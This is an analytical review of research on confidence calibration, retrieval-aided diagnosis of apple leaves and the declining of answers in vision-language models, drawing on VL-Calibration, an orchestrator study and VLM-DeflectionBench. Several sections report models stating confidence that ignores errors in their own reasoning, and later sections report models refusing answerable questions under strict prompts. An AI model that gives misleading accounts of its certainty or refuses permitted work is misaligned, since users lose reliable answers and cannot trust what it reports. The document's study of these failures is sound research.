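The researchers trained Qwen3-VL models on 12,000 visual reasoning problems and tested them on 13 benchmarks. The strongest of the ten earlier methods they compared was RLCR, which Damani and colleagues published in 2025 for text-only models. RLCR also rewards correct answers and penalises the Brier score, but it uses a single confidence score and does not estimate how well the model saw the image.

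| Model | Training | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | None | 51.6% | 0.524 | 0.421 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | RLCR | 70.4% | 0.694 | 0.167 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | VL-Calibration | 72.7% | 0.763 | 0.098 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | None | 61.0% | 0.553 | 0.401 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | RLCR | 73.1% | 0.670 | 0.171 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | VL-Calibration | 76.1% | 0.764 | 0.071 |

The rise in AUROC is the most valuable result, because Platt scaling could not have produced it. Before training, the smaller model's stated confidence was nearly useless for telling right answers from wrong ones.

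However, RLCR alone accounts for most of the improvement. For the smaller model, it produced 18.8 of the 21.1 points gained in accuracy and about four-fifths of the fall in ECE. Splitting the confidence into two scores while keeping RLCR's reward did not help by itself, with ECE at 0.164 and AUROC dropping slightly to 0.682. Adding the estimate s improved ECE to 0.121 and AUROC to 0.751, and the token-by-token penalties produced the remaining gains.

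The two scores came to measure different things. When visual confidence was between 0.8 and 0.9, reasoning confidence ranged from 0.1 to 1. The researchers also marked by hand whether the model had read the image correctly in 1,000 problems. The original model had high visual confidence whether or not it had read the image correctly, while the trained model's visual confidence was substantially lower when it had misread the image.

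To test the models without visual evidence, the researchers removed the images from DynaMath, a set of maths problems that depend on diagrams and graphs. The original 4-billion-parameter model's average confidence fell only from 0.926 to 0.698. With RLCR it fell from 0.937 to 0.532, and with VL-Calibration from 0.834 to 0.218. This is a large improvement, but a missing image is easier to notice than an unfamiliar object.

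In a review of the remaining wrong answers with a combined confidence above 0.40, the most common cause was that the model had seen something that was not there or had misread what was there. The visual score was supposed to catch such errors.

### Away from maths problems

Seven of the 13 benchmarks consist of maths or geometry, and most of the others also test reasoning. None tests whether a model can name rare objects. The next table shows how the smaller model did on questions increasingly unlike its training material. The first three rows come from *VL-Calibration* and the last two from *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, which retested the trained models in September 2026.

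| Test | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out problems from the training collection | 0.622 | 0.026 | 0.406 | 0.753 |
| MMMU-Pro, college-level questions | 0.474 | 0.335 | 0.610 | 0.735 |
| A-OKVQA, photographs and common knowledge | 0.022 | 0.017 | 0.584 | 0.695 |
| MM-Vet, mixed visual skills | 0.317 | 0.352 | 0.695 | 0.707 |
| GQA, questions about everyday photographs | 0.200 | 0.223 | 0.624 | 0.614 |

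Calibration was almost perfect on problems like those used for training and much worse on college-level questions, where RLCR did about as well (0.340). On A-OKVQA, the model was already well calibrated, so the benefit was in telling right answers from wrong ones. This ability hardly improved on MM-Vet and did not improve on GQA. The 8-billion-parameter model's ECE improved from 0.405 to 0.344 on MM-Vet and from 0.338 to 0.246 on GQA, but its AUROC fell very slightly on both.

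These results make it doubtful that the training would help much with a photograph of an unknown plant, but nobody has yet run the trained models on a test such as WorldVQA.

A single average can hide such differences. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) warns, for text-only models, that pooling all the answers lets easy subjects mask poor calibration in hard ones. VL-Calibration's average ECE of 0.098 weights each benchmark equally, which reduces this problem, but ECE on individual benchmarks still ranges from 0.017 to 0.335.

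### Whether the score depends on what the model wrote

*The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* tested in three ways whether a visual confidence score is an assessment of the description above it, as it appears to be. The researchers call the text before the score (the description, the reasoning and the answer) the trajectory.

The researchers first swapped descriptions in the trajectory for five alternative versions written by another model, and measured how much the probabilities of the scores from 0 to 10 changed from one version to another. They counted confidence as nearly unchanged if the change was at most 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. For the original Qwen3-VL-4B, about 40% of swapped descriptions left confidence nearly unchanged. After VL-Calibration training, 82% to 90% did, depending on the benchmark. The increase was smaller for the 8-billion-parameter model, from 64–73% to 70–79%.

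These figures are less worrying than they sound, because the model that wrote the alternatives had instructions to stay consistent with the image and keep the same final answer. Confidence should be about the same for two accurate descriptions. The results for swapped answers are more troubling, since replacing only the answer with another candidate left the trained 4-billion-parameter model's confidence nearly unchanged in 78% to 89% of cases, up from 58% to 72% before training.

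*ADVICE* (Seo, Lim and Kim, 2025) had already found this in text-only models and identified it as a main cause of overconfidence. However, *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* reports that training with RLCR and another method, ConfTuner, reduced the problem without removing it.

In the second test, the researchers hid part of the description and reasoning from the model while it produced its score. Confidence fell modestly as they hid 25%, 50% and then 75% of the tokens, but rose again when they hid them all. The model could still base its score on the image, the question and its answer. The random gaps may also have lowered confidence by making the text look garbled. Even so, if the score depended heavily on the reasoning, it should not have recovered when all the reasoning was hidden.

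The third test measured how confidence changed around hesitation phrases such as "wait" or "let me recheck". At least one appeared in 22.5% of the original model's responses and 57.2% of the trained model's. The researchers cut the text off just before each phrase and again after the sentence that followed, then compared the confidence at the two points. It moved by no more than 0.02 in 78.5% of cases for the original model and 49.0% for the trained model. The trained model's confidence therefore moved more often, but it did not consistently fall. It should not fall every time, since a recheck can confirm the first result. But in one of the paper's examples, the original model used six such phrases, answered incorrectly and still gave its confidence as 9 out of 10.

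### The trajectory-grounding score

ECE and AUROC compare confidence with correctness, so neither can detect this problem. The researchers therefore propose a trajectory-grounding score (TGS) in two forms:

TGS-self = average confidence with the model's own text visible − average confidence with it hidden

TGS-pair = average confidence with a sound text − average confidence with one planted error

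TGS-pair uses about 18,300 pairs of texts for each kind of error: a false detail in the description, a faulty step in the reasoning or a wrong answer. If confidence is 0.85 with a correct count of the objects in a picture and 0.80 with a false one, the pair scores 0.05. A score near zero means the text makes little difference to confidence. A negative score means confidence is higher with the text hidden or with the error included.

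| Model | TGS-self before | TGS-self after | TGS-pair before | TGS-pair after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.043 | −0.012 | 0.059 | 0.053 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.079 | −0.018 | 0.084 | 0.065 |

A planted error lowered confidence by only 5 to 8 points out of 100, with or without VL-Calibration. The small drop in TGS-pair for the 4-billion-parameter model is within the margin of error. TGS-self clearly fell for both models, to about zero for the smaller one and slightly below zero for the larger.

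A low TGS-pair is not always a fault. When the researchers planted an error in the description or the reasoning, they kept the correct final answer, so a model that could see the answer was right had good reason to stay confident in it. The errors were also subtle, changing a median of about 1.6% of the words in the descriptions. When another VLM was asked which of two descriptions contained the error, it chose correctly 75.5% of the time, against 50% for guessing. But VL-Calibration's visual score is meant to rate the description itself, so it should fall when the description contains an error, even if the final answer is correct.

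### How much this matters

The researchers suggest that a model can reach a low ECE by learning how often it is right on each type of question, without checking any particular answer. In an invented example, a model gets 90 of 100 bar chart questions right and 40 of 100 geometry questions right. It states a confidence of 0.9 for every bar chart question and 0.4 for every geometry question. Its ECE is 0 and its AUROC is about 0.77, slightly higher than VL-Calibration's average, even though it states the same confidence for right and wrong answers within each type.

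Such a model would still be useful, because a teacher could trust most of its bar-chart answers and check its geometry answers. This would keep working if geometry questions became more common, since each score would still match the model's accuracy on that type of question. The scores become too high when the questions within a type get harder. For example, "What plant is this?" is the same question whether the photograph shows a daisy or poison hemlock. If the model learned its confidence mostly from common plants, it will be too confident about rare ones.

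Li and colleagues provide the best evidence that confidence can be useful without depending on the reasoning. They trained text-only models to output a confidence score before writing an answer, using the share of successful attempts at each question as the target. After training on maths alone, Qwen2.5-3B's ECE fell from 0.54 to 0.09 on maths and from 0.66 to 0.14 on factual questions. But when they trained a separate model to predict success from the question alone, its predictions clustered around 0.5 and did not transfer reliably to other subjects. Training the model that answers the questions seems to have made its estimates of its own ability more general.

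VL-Calibration may have done something similar with images. Its confidence fell sharply when the researchers removed the diagrams, so it depends on the image, even if it depends little on what the model writes about it. A score like this could warn that a picture is hard to read, but it doesn't show that the model has checked its description. Someone might also tamper with the pictures. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) found in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* that deliberate changes to an image can corrupt a model's confidence signals without changing its answer.

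Whether the confidence score must also depend on the text depends on how the score will be used. Seo and colleagues propose fine-tuning text-only models so that confidence depends on the answer given, and a similar method might work for descriptions of images. This dependence would matter most for systems such as *SAVOR* (2026), which rewards confidence grounded in the image and uses it to decide when a model should try to correct itself. If the score reflected only how hard a question looks, the system would send right and wrong answers to the same question back for correction equally often.

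## Combining trust scores and similar images to diagnose apple leaves

A developer can give the model more evidence about an unfamiliar image, such as similar pictures that are already labelled, instead of adjusting its confidence score. Roumeliotis, Sapkota and colleagues (2025), in *Orchestrator-Agent Trust*, tried this on diseased apple leaves and combined it with scores for how far to trust each model's confidence. Accuracy rose from 48.13% to 85.63%, probably mostly because of the retrieved pictures. There is little sign that the trust scores helped.

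### Two visual agents and an orchestrator

The researchers used 800 photographs of apple leaves that were healthy or had black rot, rust or scab. They used 512 for training, 128 for validation and 160 for testing. The visual agents were two VLMs, OpenAI's GPT-4o and a 7-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-VL. Given a photograph, each agent produced a label, a short reason and a confidence between 0 and 1.

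A third model, OpenAI's o3-mini, acted as the orchestrator. It read the two answers and chose the final label without seeing the leaf. The researchers wanted a model that could not process images, so that its own judgment of the leaf would not bias the decision.

The researchers tested three set-ups. In the first, the agents had no training on leaves and no other help. In the second, they fine-tuned both agents on the labelled training photographs. In the third, they used the original agents, without fine-tuning, and added trust scores, retrieved images and a second look at each leaf.

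| Set-up | Qwen-2.5-VL | GPT-4o | Orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 45.00% | 56.88% | 48.13% |
| Fine-tuned agents | 95.63% | 98.13% | 97.50% |
| Trust scores, retrieved images and a second look | 73.13% | 87.50% | 85.63% |

The paper's headline improvement of 77.94% is relative. The orchestrator went from 77 correct answers out of 160 to 137, a gain of 37.5 percentage points in accuracy.

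GPT-4o alone did better than the orchestrator in all three set-ups, by 14 leaves in the first, one with fine-tuned agents and three in the full system. Overconfidence is a likely reason. In the first set-up, Qwen's average confidence was 0.943 and GPT-4o's was 0.874, although Qwen was right less often. An orchestrator that can't see the leaf and goes by stated confidence will tend to choose the less accurate agent.

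### How the full system handles a leaf

The third set-up works as follows:

1. Before the test, the researchers run both agents on the 512 training photographs without showing them the labels. They compare the answers with the labels to give each agent a trust profile, a set of numbers that describes how reliable its confidence is.
2. Each agent labels the test leaf and states its confidence.
3. The orchestrator reads both answers along with the trust profiles. If an agent's trust score is below a threshold, the orchestrator asks for a second look.
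4. CLIP turns the photograph into a list of 512 numbers, and a search finds the labelled photographs in a reference library whose numbers are most similar.
5. The retrieved photographs vote on the label, and more similar ones count for slightly more.
6. Each agent receives its earlier answer and the result of the search, then keeps its label or changes it.
7. The orchestrator reads the new answers and chooses the final label.

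The vote for a category c is its share of the total similarity:

vote(c) = (sum of sᵢ over retrieved photographs labelled c) / (sum of sᵢ over all retrieved photographs)

Here sᵢ is the cosine similarity between the test leaf and retrieved photograph i. Suppose the search returns two photographs of rust, with similarities of 0.92 and 0.90, and one of scab, with 0.88. Rust gets 1.82 / 2.70 = 0.67 and scab gets 0.33.

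A plain count of two votes to one gives almost the same result, because the similarities are so close. The weights seem to have made just as little difference in practice. In a sample output from the paper, the scores are 0.5005 for scab, 0.3996 for healthy and 0.0999 for rust. These look like the shares from ten photographs with nearly equal similarities, five of scab, four of healthy leaves and one of rust.

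This vote handles unfamiliar images poorly because dividing by the total removes any information about how similar the retrieved photographs are to the leaf overall. If the three similarities were 0.52, 0.50 and 0.48, rust would get 0.68, slightly more than before, even though nothing in the library resembled the leaf. A leaf with a disease outside the four known categories would still get scores for those categories that add up to 1. The raw similarities might reveal the problem, but the method does not set a minimum similarity.

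The paper's appendix follows one leaf through the system. Qwen first called it scab and GPT-4o called it rust, both with a confidence of 0.85. Every retrieved photograph showed rust. The orchestrator asked both agents to reconsider given the search results and told them they could keep their answers if they were confident. Qwen switched to rust with a confidence of 0.95, while GPT-4o kept its answer and raised its confidence to 1.0. The orchestrator chose rust with a confidence of 0.975.

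### What the trust profiles contained

Both agents were badly overconfident on the training photographs.

| Measure on 512 photographs | Qwen-2.5-VL | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 49.2% | 58.4% |
| Average confidence | 0.945 | 0.877 |
| Average confidence when right | 0.950 | 0.890 |
| Average confidence when wrong | 0.941 | 0.860 |
| Expected calibration error (ECE) | 0.453 | 0.293 |
| Correlation between confidence and being right | 0.126 | 0.361 |
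| "Overconfidence ratio" | 0.508 | 0.416 |

Qwen's confidence was nearly useless for finding its errors, since it differed by only 0.009 between right and wrong answers. GPT-4o's difference of 0.030 was somewhat informative because its scores covered a narrow range. The paper does not report AUROC, but if the scores followed bell curves, the correlations would correspond to an AUROC of roughly 0.57 for Qwen and 0.71 for GPT-4o.

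The reported values of two other trust measures do not match their definitions. One is the overconfidence ratio, which Roumeliotis and colleagues define as the share of high-confidence answers that are wrong. Their formula counts only answers with confidence above 0.9, but the reported ratios, 260/512 for Qwen and 213/512 for GPT-4o, are out of all 512 photographs. GPT-4o can't have stated more than 0.9 every time, because its average was 0.877. The researchers must have used a much lower cut-off or none at all. As reported, the ratio is the error rate, 100% minus accuracy.

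The paper also uses "CG" for two different measures. In the methods, CG stands for "consistency gap", the share of images on which an agent changes its label when the researchers reword the prompt. In the results, it stands for "confidence gap", the difference between average confidence on right and wrong answers. The published values, 0.009 and 0.030, are confidence gaps. The paper gives no figures for how consistent the agents were when the wording changed.

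Even with correct measures, this kind of trust profile has limited use because an agent's profile is the same for every leaf. The orchestrator could use it to prefer GPT-4o to Qwen, but not to decide which of GPT-4o's answers to doubt.

### What raised the accuracy

The system was meant to use trust scores to select which answers the agents should reconsider. In the experiment, both agents' profiles were below the threshold, so every leaf was sent back. The experiment therefore didn't test whether the trigger could separate doubtful answers from reliable ones. A system without the trigger would have retrieved the same photographs and asked the same agents to reconsider.

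The agents did not receive the trust scores either. For the second look, they were given their own earlier answers and the result of the image search. GPT-4o's rise from 56.88% to 87.50% must therefore come from the search, the request to reconsider, or both. The search is much more likely to be the cause, because a request to reconsider adds no information about the leaf.

The paper's section on ablations, which are tests that remove one part of a system to see what it contributes, compares only the three complete set-ups. The researchers did not test retrieval without trust scores, trust scores without retrieval, or a second look with neither.

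They also did not report how often the vote among similar labelled photographs was right by itself. This omission matters because such a vote is a standard way to classify images and needs no VLM. The other figures suggest that the vote would have done well. According to the paper, GPT-4o got 140 of the 160 leaves right. It kept its answer against the recommendation on 20 leaves and was right on only 3 of them, so it was right on 137 of the rest. If its final answers on the rest matched the vote, the vote alone was right on at least 137 leaves, which is close to GPT-4o's total or better.

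Roumeliotis and colleagues call the system "zero-shot", which usually means that a model does a task without training or examples for it. The agents' weights did stay the same. But every photograph in the reference library has a label, and the trust profiles required labels for 512 more, unless the library reused some of them. The paper's claim that the system needs no labelled training data is therefore misleading.

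The system's main advantage is that a developer can add a photograph to the library or replace an agent with a newer model without retraining the agents. The researchers argue that fine-tuning would become too expensive in a system with hundreds of agents. For this task, though, fine-tuning GPT-4o took about half an hour and cost only $47.53, and the resulting model diagnosed 17 more test leaves correctly than GPT-4o with retrieval.

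### When the orchestrator chose the wrong agent

In Roumeliotis and colleagues' full system, the orchestrator's label differed from GPT-4o's on 36 leaves and from Qwen's on 22, so it agreed more often with Qwen, the less reliable agent. This seems to contradict their claim that the trust profiles led the orchestrator to give GPT-4o's answers more weight.

The orchestrator was right in 21 of its 22 disagreements with Qwen and 16 of its 36 disagreements with GPT-4o. The overall scores imply that GPT-4o was right in 19 of the other 20. Qwen's average confidence was still higher than GPT-4o's after the second look (0.916 against 0.890), so the orchestrator may have continued to follow stated confidence. It classified three fewer leaves correctly than GPT-4o, a difference that could be chance in such a small sample, but there is no evidence that it improved on GPT-4o, the better agent.

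It also can't catch an error when both agents confidently give the same wrong label, because it can't see the leaf and nothing in their answers indicates a mistake. In the appendix example, it cited the agents' "complete agreement" to support its decision. The researchers first noticed this problem with the fine-tuned agents and added the image search partly to address it, but they report that the problem remained in the full system.

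The published counts suggest that such errors were rare on these leaves. Of the orchestrator's 23 errors, 20 were on leaves where it disagreed with GPT-4o, and only two or three can have been cases where both agents and the orchestrator gave the same wrong label. Assuming the orchestrator always chose one of the agents' labels, the agents agreed on 102 leaves and were right on 100 of them. On the 58 leaves where they disagreed, the orchestrator was right 37 times (64%).

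On the training photographs, agreement between the agents therefore seems to have been a much better sign of a right answer than either agent's stated confidence. A grower could accept the answers the agents agree on and have a person check the rest. This might work less well on unfamiliar leaves because both agents receive the same retrieved photographs. If those photographs point to the wrong disease, both agents may switch to it and agree on a wrong answer.

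### Right answers changed to wrong ones

On the second look, GPT-4o also changed 3 right answers to wrong ones, and Qwen changed 22. If the agents' first answers were as accurate as in the first set-up, GPT-4o started with 91 right answers and Qwen with 72, so Qwen lost almost a third of its right answers. Both still became more accurate overall. On the same assumption, GPT-4o corrected 52 wrong answers and Qwen corrected 67.

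However, the figures for Qwen are inconsistent. The paper reports that Qwen kept its original label on 47 leaves when asked to reconsider, and that 5 of those labels were right. The 42 wrong answers it kept and the 22 right answers it changed to wrong ones make at least 64 errors, but an accuracy of 73.13% means that Qwen made only 43. At least one of these counts must be wrong or measure something other than what the paper describes. The figures for GPT-4o are consistent, since the 17 wrong answers it kept and the 3 right answers it changed to wrong ones account for its 20 errors.

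The researchers attribute Qwen's changes to greater sensitivity to the prompt. Qwen may have changed its answer because it was asked to reconsider, even when the retrieved photographs gave it little reason to. The trigger made this worse by sending back every answer for reconsideration, including the right ones. The Verifier agent that Madhusudhan and colleagues tested had a similar drawback.

Sending back only doubtful answers would put fewer correct answers at risk, but the system would need a good way to identify the doubtful ones. Qwen's stated confidence could not identify them. Disagreement between the agents' first answers might work better, though the researchers did not test using it to decide which answers to send back.

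### Confidence after the second look

The paper gives ECE for the agents only before the second look, and shows calibration curves but no ECE for the full system. The appendix gives average confidence on the test leaves, and ECE must be at least the difference between that average and accuracy.

| | Accuracy, no help | Average confidence, no help | Gap in points | Accuracy, full system | Average confidence, full system | Gap in points |
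|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-VL | 45.0% | 94.3% | 49.3 | 73.1% | 91.6% | 18.5 |
| GPT-4o | 56.9% | 87.4% | 30.5 | 87.5% | 89.0% | 1.5 |
| Orchestrator | 48.1% | 91.7% | 43.6 | 85.6% | 91.6% | 6.0 |

The gaps shrank a lot, mostly because accuracy rose. The orchestrator's average confidence hardly changed, and GPT-4o's went up. Only Qwen's fell, by 2.7 points. Roumeliotis and colleagues describe the agents as more cautious after the second look, but their comparison is with the fine-tuned agents, whose average confidence was even higher.

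The models stated about 90% confidence whether they were right half the time or most of the time. With good retrieved photographs, their accuracy happened to be close to that figure. If the leaves were harder to diagnose or the photo library less suitable, accuracy would probably drop while confidence stayed high, and most of the original gap between the two would return.

The confidence scores spread out more after the second look, which may be an improvement. The lowest score fell from 0.80 to 0.60 for Qwen and from 0.70 to 0.60 for GPT-4o. If the low scores went mainly to wrong answers, confidence became more useful for finding errors. The paper does not report average confidence for right and wrong answers after the second look, so this is unknown.

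### Laboratory leaves and field photographs

The 800 photographs probably come from PlantVillage, a public collection of leaf pictures. Most of the team had used it a few months earlier for *Plant Disease Detection through Multimodal Large Language Models and Convolutional Neural Networks*, in which a fine-tuned GPT-4o reached the same score on apple leaves, 98.12%. ResNet-50, a conventional image classifier, scored 96.88% in that study. If the test leaves were the same, ResNet-50, a much smaller model trained on labelled photographs, beat the system of two VLMs and an orchestrator by 11 points.

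PlantVillage pictures are also easier to classify than pictures a grower would take. They show single leaves against uniform backgrounds in consistent light, and standard classifiers have exceeded 99% accuracy on them. Sapkota, Roumeliotis and colleagues (2026), in *Fusing Perceptual Vision Experts with Multimodal LLMs for Explainable Plant Disease Diagnosis*, cite earlier findings that similar classifiers do much worse in fields, where leaves overlap and the light varies. They acknowledge that their earlier work relied on public or laboratory pictures.

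This follow-up, from August 2026, mentions the trust system but does not test it again. Instead, two trained image classifiers each propose labels with confidence scores, and a small VLM looks at the leaf and the proposals, then chooses the final label. One test used PlantDoc, a set of leaf photographs from the internet in 27 categories. The better classifier was right on 63.9% of the 252 test leaves, and the paper reports 68.5% for Google's Gemma 4 E4B.

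However, the 68.5% excludes 14 leaves for which the software could not read Gemma's output. If those count as errors, Gemma got 64.7% right, or 163 of 252 leaves, only two more leaves than the better classifier. Under the same count, the other VLM, Alibaba's Qwen3.5 4B, drops from 67.2% to 65.1%. As with the apple leaves, a second model that reviewed the first answers added little to the best single source.

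Gemma rejected both classifiers' top choices on 22 leaves and was right on 3 of them. Sapkota and colleagues conclude that a VLM should choose between the classifiers' answers rather than propose its own. But their four categories of decision add up to all 252 leaves, so the 14 unreadable outputs were probably counted as rejections. If so, Gemma was right on 3 of only 8 actual rejections, which is weaker evidence for their conclusion.

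The researchers then tested the design on pictures of three tomato diseases taken by a field robot. The better classifier scored 99.8% on the first set and 98.3% on the second, and Gemma scored 99.3% and 98.9%. Accuracy on new plants would probably be lower, because the robot took pictures up to about a second apart and the researchers divided them at random. The training and test sets could therefore contain nearly identical views of the same leaf, as the researchers acknowledge.

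A reference library can have the same flaw if it contains another picture of the test leaf. The search will find that picture, and the vote will look more accurate than it would be on leaves from a new tree. The apple-leaf paper does not describe a check for such near-copies or give the size of the library.

Rare diseases would be even harder to diagnose. Arshad, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, note that labelled pictures of crop diseases are much scarcer than those of insects or weeds. If a search returns ten photographs with nearly equal similarities and the library has only four of a rare disease, that disease can receive at most about 40% of the vote. A common disease that looks similar could receive more, even if the search found all four photographs.

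## When the retrieved documents are incomplete or wrong

The apple-leaf library held labelled photographs of every disease in the test. Searching for just any object is less dependable. *CRAG-MM* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes an image search built for a set of questions, mostly about pictures from smart glasses. The index covered about 93% of the things in the questions, but searching with the whole picture found the right thing only 52% of the time. Cropping the picture by hand raised this to 58%. A visual agent that relies on such a search will often receive documents about something else, and it should then decline to answer.

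In *Benchmarking Deflection and Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Moratelli, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested whether VLMs abstain, or "deflect", in such cases. They released their benchmark, VLM-DeflectionBench, in April 2026.

### 2,775 questions and four conditions

The researchers pooled about 45,900 questions from six existing sets and kept 2,775. Of these, 1,646 came from InfoSeek, which asks for facts about things in pictures. Another 826 came from WebQA, where the question usually names the thing in words and the pictures are among the documents. The selection worked as follows:

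1. Four open models (Gemma3-27B, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, InternVL3-38B and VL-Rethinker-72B) answered each question without documents. The researchers kept a question only if all four gave a wrong answer.
2. They paired each remaining question with supporting documents, which contain the answer, and with distractors. If the source set had no distractors, they searched for Wikipedia passages or similar pictures that were not among the supporting documents.
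3. The four models tried again with the documents. The researchers discarded a question if all four still failed with the supporting documents. They also removed any distractor that let a model answer correctly, and dropped questions with fewer than five distractors left.

They then tested each model with no documents, only supporting documents, only distractors, and a mixture of both. The main tests used two distractors per question. Questions had 1.9 supporting documents on average, so the mixture was about half and half.

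OpenAI's GPT-4o marked each response as right, wrong or declined, and a human rater agreed with 92.6% of its marks in a sample of 400. Every wrong answer counts as a hallucination, whether the model invented it, copied it from a distractor or misread a supporting document. In one example, Claude Opus 4 read the letters on a tower in Nagoya as "MODE GAKUEN" and counted ten, which is correct for that name. The reference answer is 11, so the response counted as a hallucination.

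The models did not state their confidence, so the results can't show calibration or AUROC. They show only whether a model answered and whether it was right.

### Results in the four conditions

Each cell below gives the percentages of wrong, declined and right responses, in that order.

| Model | No documents | Supporting documents | Mixture | Distractors only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 74.8 / 1.5 / 23.7 | 12.6 / 14.3 / 73.1 | 25.5 / 15.0 / 59.5 | 34.7 / 61.2 / 4.1 |
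| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.5 / 7.5 / 27.0 | 13.9 / 26.3 / 59.8 | 20.5 / 28.5 / 51.0 | 22.2 / 76.1 / 1.7 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 28.3 / 65.0 / 6.7 | 9.2 / 41.7 / 49.1 | 8.5 / 59.4 / 32.1 | 11.1 / 88.3 / 0.7 |
| InternVL3-38B | 93.8 / 1.4 / 4.8 | 22.6 / 13.2 / 64.2 | 33.9 / 15.8 / 50.3 | 42.3 / 55.2 / 2.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 92.3 / 4.5 / 3.2 | 33.9 / 5.1 / 61.0 | 49.5 / 5.3 / 45.2 | 83.9 / 13.7 / 2.4 |
| Ovis2-16B | 70.8 / 25.2 / 4.0 | 31.4 / 4.2 / 64.4 | 35.2 / 3.7 / 61.1 | 71.9 / 24.2 / 3.9 |

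Supporting documents reduced wrong answers for all 19 models with listed results (the paper refers to 20). Adding distractors to those documents lowered accuracy for every model and raised the share of wrong answers for every model except Claude Opus 4. For GPT-5, supporting documents cut the share of wrong answers by 62 points, and adding distractors raised it by 13. For Qwen2.5-VL-32B, the figures were 58 and 16.

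Some of the mixture figures are uncertain. Claude Opus 4's results on the six source sets add up to about 41% right and 50% declined, but the paper's totals are 32% and 59%. The share of wrong answers is the same in both. Keye-1.5-8B, a small open model, has an accuracy of 47.6% in one table and 56.0% in another.

With only supporting documents, Claude Opus 4 declined 41.7% of the questions and GPT-5 declined 14.3%. Declining more often did not make Claude's answers more reliable, since 84% of them were right, compared with 85% of GPT-5's. It was more useful when distractors were present. In the mixture, about 79% of Claude's answers were right (83% by the source-set figures), compared with 70% of GPT-5's.

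### Why the no-document results look so bad

Without documents, Qwen2.5-VL-32B answered 92.3% of the questions wrongly, mostly because of how the researchers chose the questions. It was one of the four models used to filter them, so the benchmark contains only questions it had already answered wrongly. Suppose a model gets 400 of 1,000 questions right, declines 300 and gets 300 wrong. Only the last 300 can enter the benchmark, and the model will get nearly all of them wrong if tested again, even though its error rate on the original 1,000 was 30%.

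The selection removes questions that the filter models declined to answer as well as those they answered correctly, so it also makes these models look less willing to decline than they are. It affects models outside the filter too, because different models tend to fail on the same questions. As the researchers added filter models one at a time, the share of wrong answers rose for three models outside the filter.

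CRAG-MM did not select questions that models had failed, so comparing it with VLM-DeflectionBench gives an idea of how much such selection matters. Both studies tested Gemini 2.5 Flash without documents and encouraged it to decline if unsure. The model answered 70.8% of questions wrongly in VLM-DeflectionBench and 25.4% in CRAG-MM. The questions and prompts differ in other ways, so selection may not account for the whole gap.

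The benefit of retrieval also looks smaller in CRAG-MM. In VLM-DeflectionBench, Gemini 2.5 Flash's wrong answers fell from 70.8% with no documents to 20.7% with the mixture. In CRAG-MM, image and web search raised the model's right answers from 36.6% to 49.9%, but its wrong answers also rose slightly, to 27.5%. Part of the difference comes from CRAG-MM's imperfect search. The rest is probably because VLM-DeflectionBench chose questions that models had answered wrongly, so retrieval had many more wrong answers to remove.

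GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro got about a quarter of the questions right without documents. Moratelli and colleagues suspect that the two models had seen the source datasets in training. The two models may also know more than the four filter models.

### Declining when the right document is there

Some refusals that look needless are reasonable. One question was about the habitat of the animal in a picture, and the supporting document described the habitat of the agile frog. Ovis2-16B answered correctly by repeating the description. Claude Opus 4 declined to answer because nothing in the document showed that the animal in the picture was an agile frog.

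The document supplies the fact, but the model still has to recognise the animal in the picture. This may be why Claude declined 53.0% of InfoSeek questions with supporting documents but only 21.1% of WebQA questions, which usually name the thing they ask about. It can't be the whole reason, because Claude declined only 26.5% of Encyclopedic-VQA questions, which also ask about things in pictures.

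Ovis2-16B has the opposite weakness. It declined to answer only 4.2% of questions when given supporting documents, but answered 71.9% incorrectly when given only distractors. A model that treated every document as being about the pictured object would produce this pattern. It would do well when the search found the right documents, but would repeat facts about the wrong animal when the search failed.

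### Stricter prompts

In the main tests, a "moderate" prompt told the models to answer only if confident and to abstain if they were uncertain or had too little information. Moratelli and colleagues also tested four models with no such instruction, with a soft prompt that allowed them to abstain, and with a severe prompt that required them to refuse if there was any doubt. The table compares the two extremes. Its first two columns of figures are calculated from the published results.

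| Model | Instruction | Mixture: questions answered | Mixture: answers that were right | Distractors only: wrong | No documents: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keye-1.5-8B | None | 95% | 62% | 74.9% | 90.9% |
| Keye-1.5-8B | Severe | 57% | 63% | 21.3% | 17.1% |
| Ovis2-16B | None | 99% | 58% | 89.7% | 85.1% |
| Ovis2-16B | Severe | 79% | 65% | 36.0% | 9.8% |
| Mistral-Small-3.1 | None | 83% | 69% | 40.2% | 60.3% |
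| Mistral-Small-3.1 | Severe | 10% | 91% | 1.6% | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4 | None | 48% | 79% | 11.9% | 54.6% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Severe | 38% | 85% | 7.1% | 1.6% |

The severe prompt greatly reduced wrong answers when nothing supported an answer. In the mixture, its effect depended on whether the model declined the questions it was likely to get wrong. Keye answered far fewer questions, but its answers were hardly more accurate, so it was declining almost at random. Mistral's answers became much more accurate, but it answered only one question in ten.

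When all the documents were good, the severe prompt also led to more refusals, and accuracy fell from 52.4% to 40.0% for Claude and from 68.0% to 37.5% for Keye.

How often a model declines to answer can depend heavily on the prompt. With the moderate prompt, Mistral declined 61.6% of the questions in the mixture. With no instruction, it declined only 16.9% and got 57.7% right, close to GPT-5's 59.5% with the moderate prompt.

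### Fewer wrong answers with distractors than with nothing

Of the 19 models, 18 gave wrong answers less often with distractors alone than with no documents. GPT-5's rate of wrong answers fell from 74.8% to 34.7%. The moderate prompt was the same in all four conditions, so a difference in prompts doesn't explain this. Three of the four models in the table above show the same effect with no instruction to abstain, so the moderate prompt's mention of insufficient information isn't necessary for the effect.

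Part of the drop comes from how the researchers selected the questions. They chose ones that models had answered wrongly without documents, which raises the share of wrong answers in that condition more than in the others. The drop averaged 37 points for the four models used to filter the questions and 27 points for the other 15. Selection may also explain some of the drop for the other 15, but it probably doesn't explain all of GPT-5's 40-point drop.

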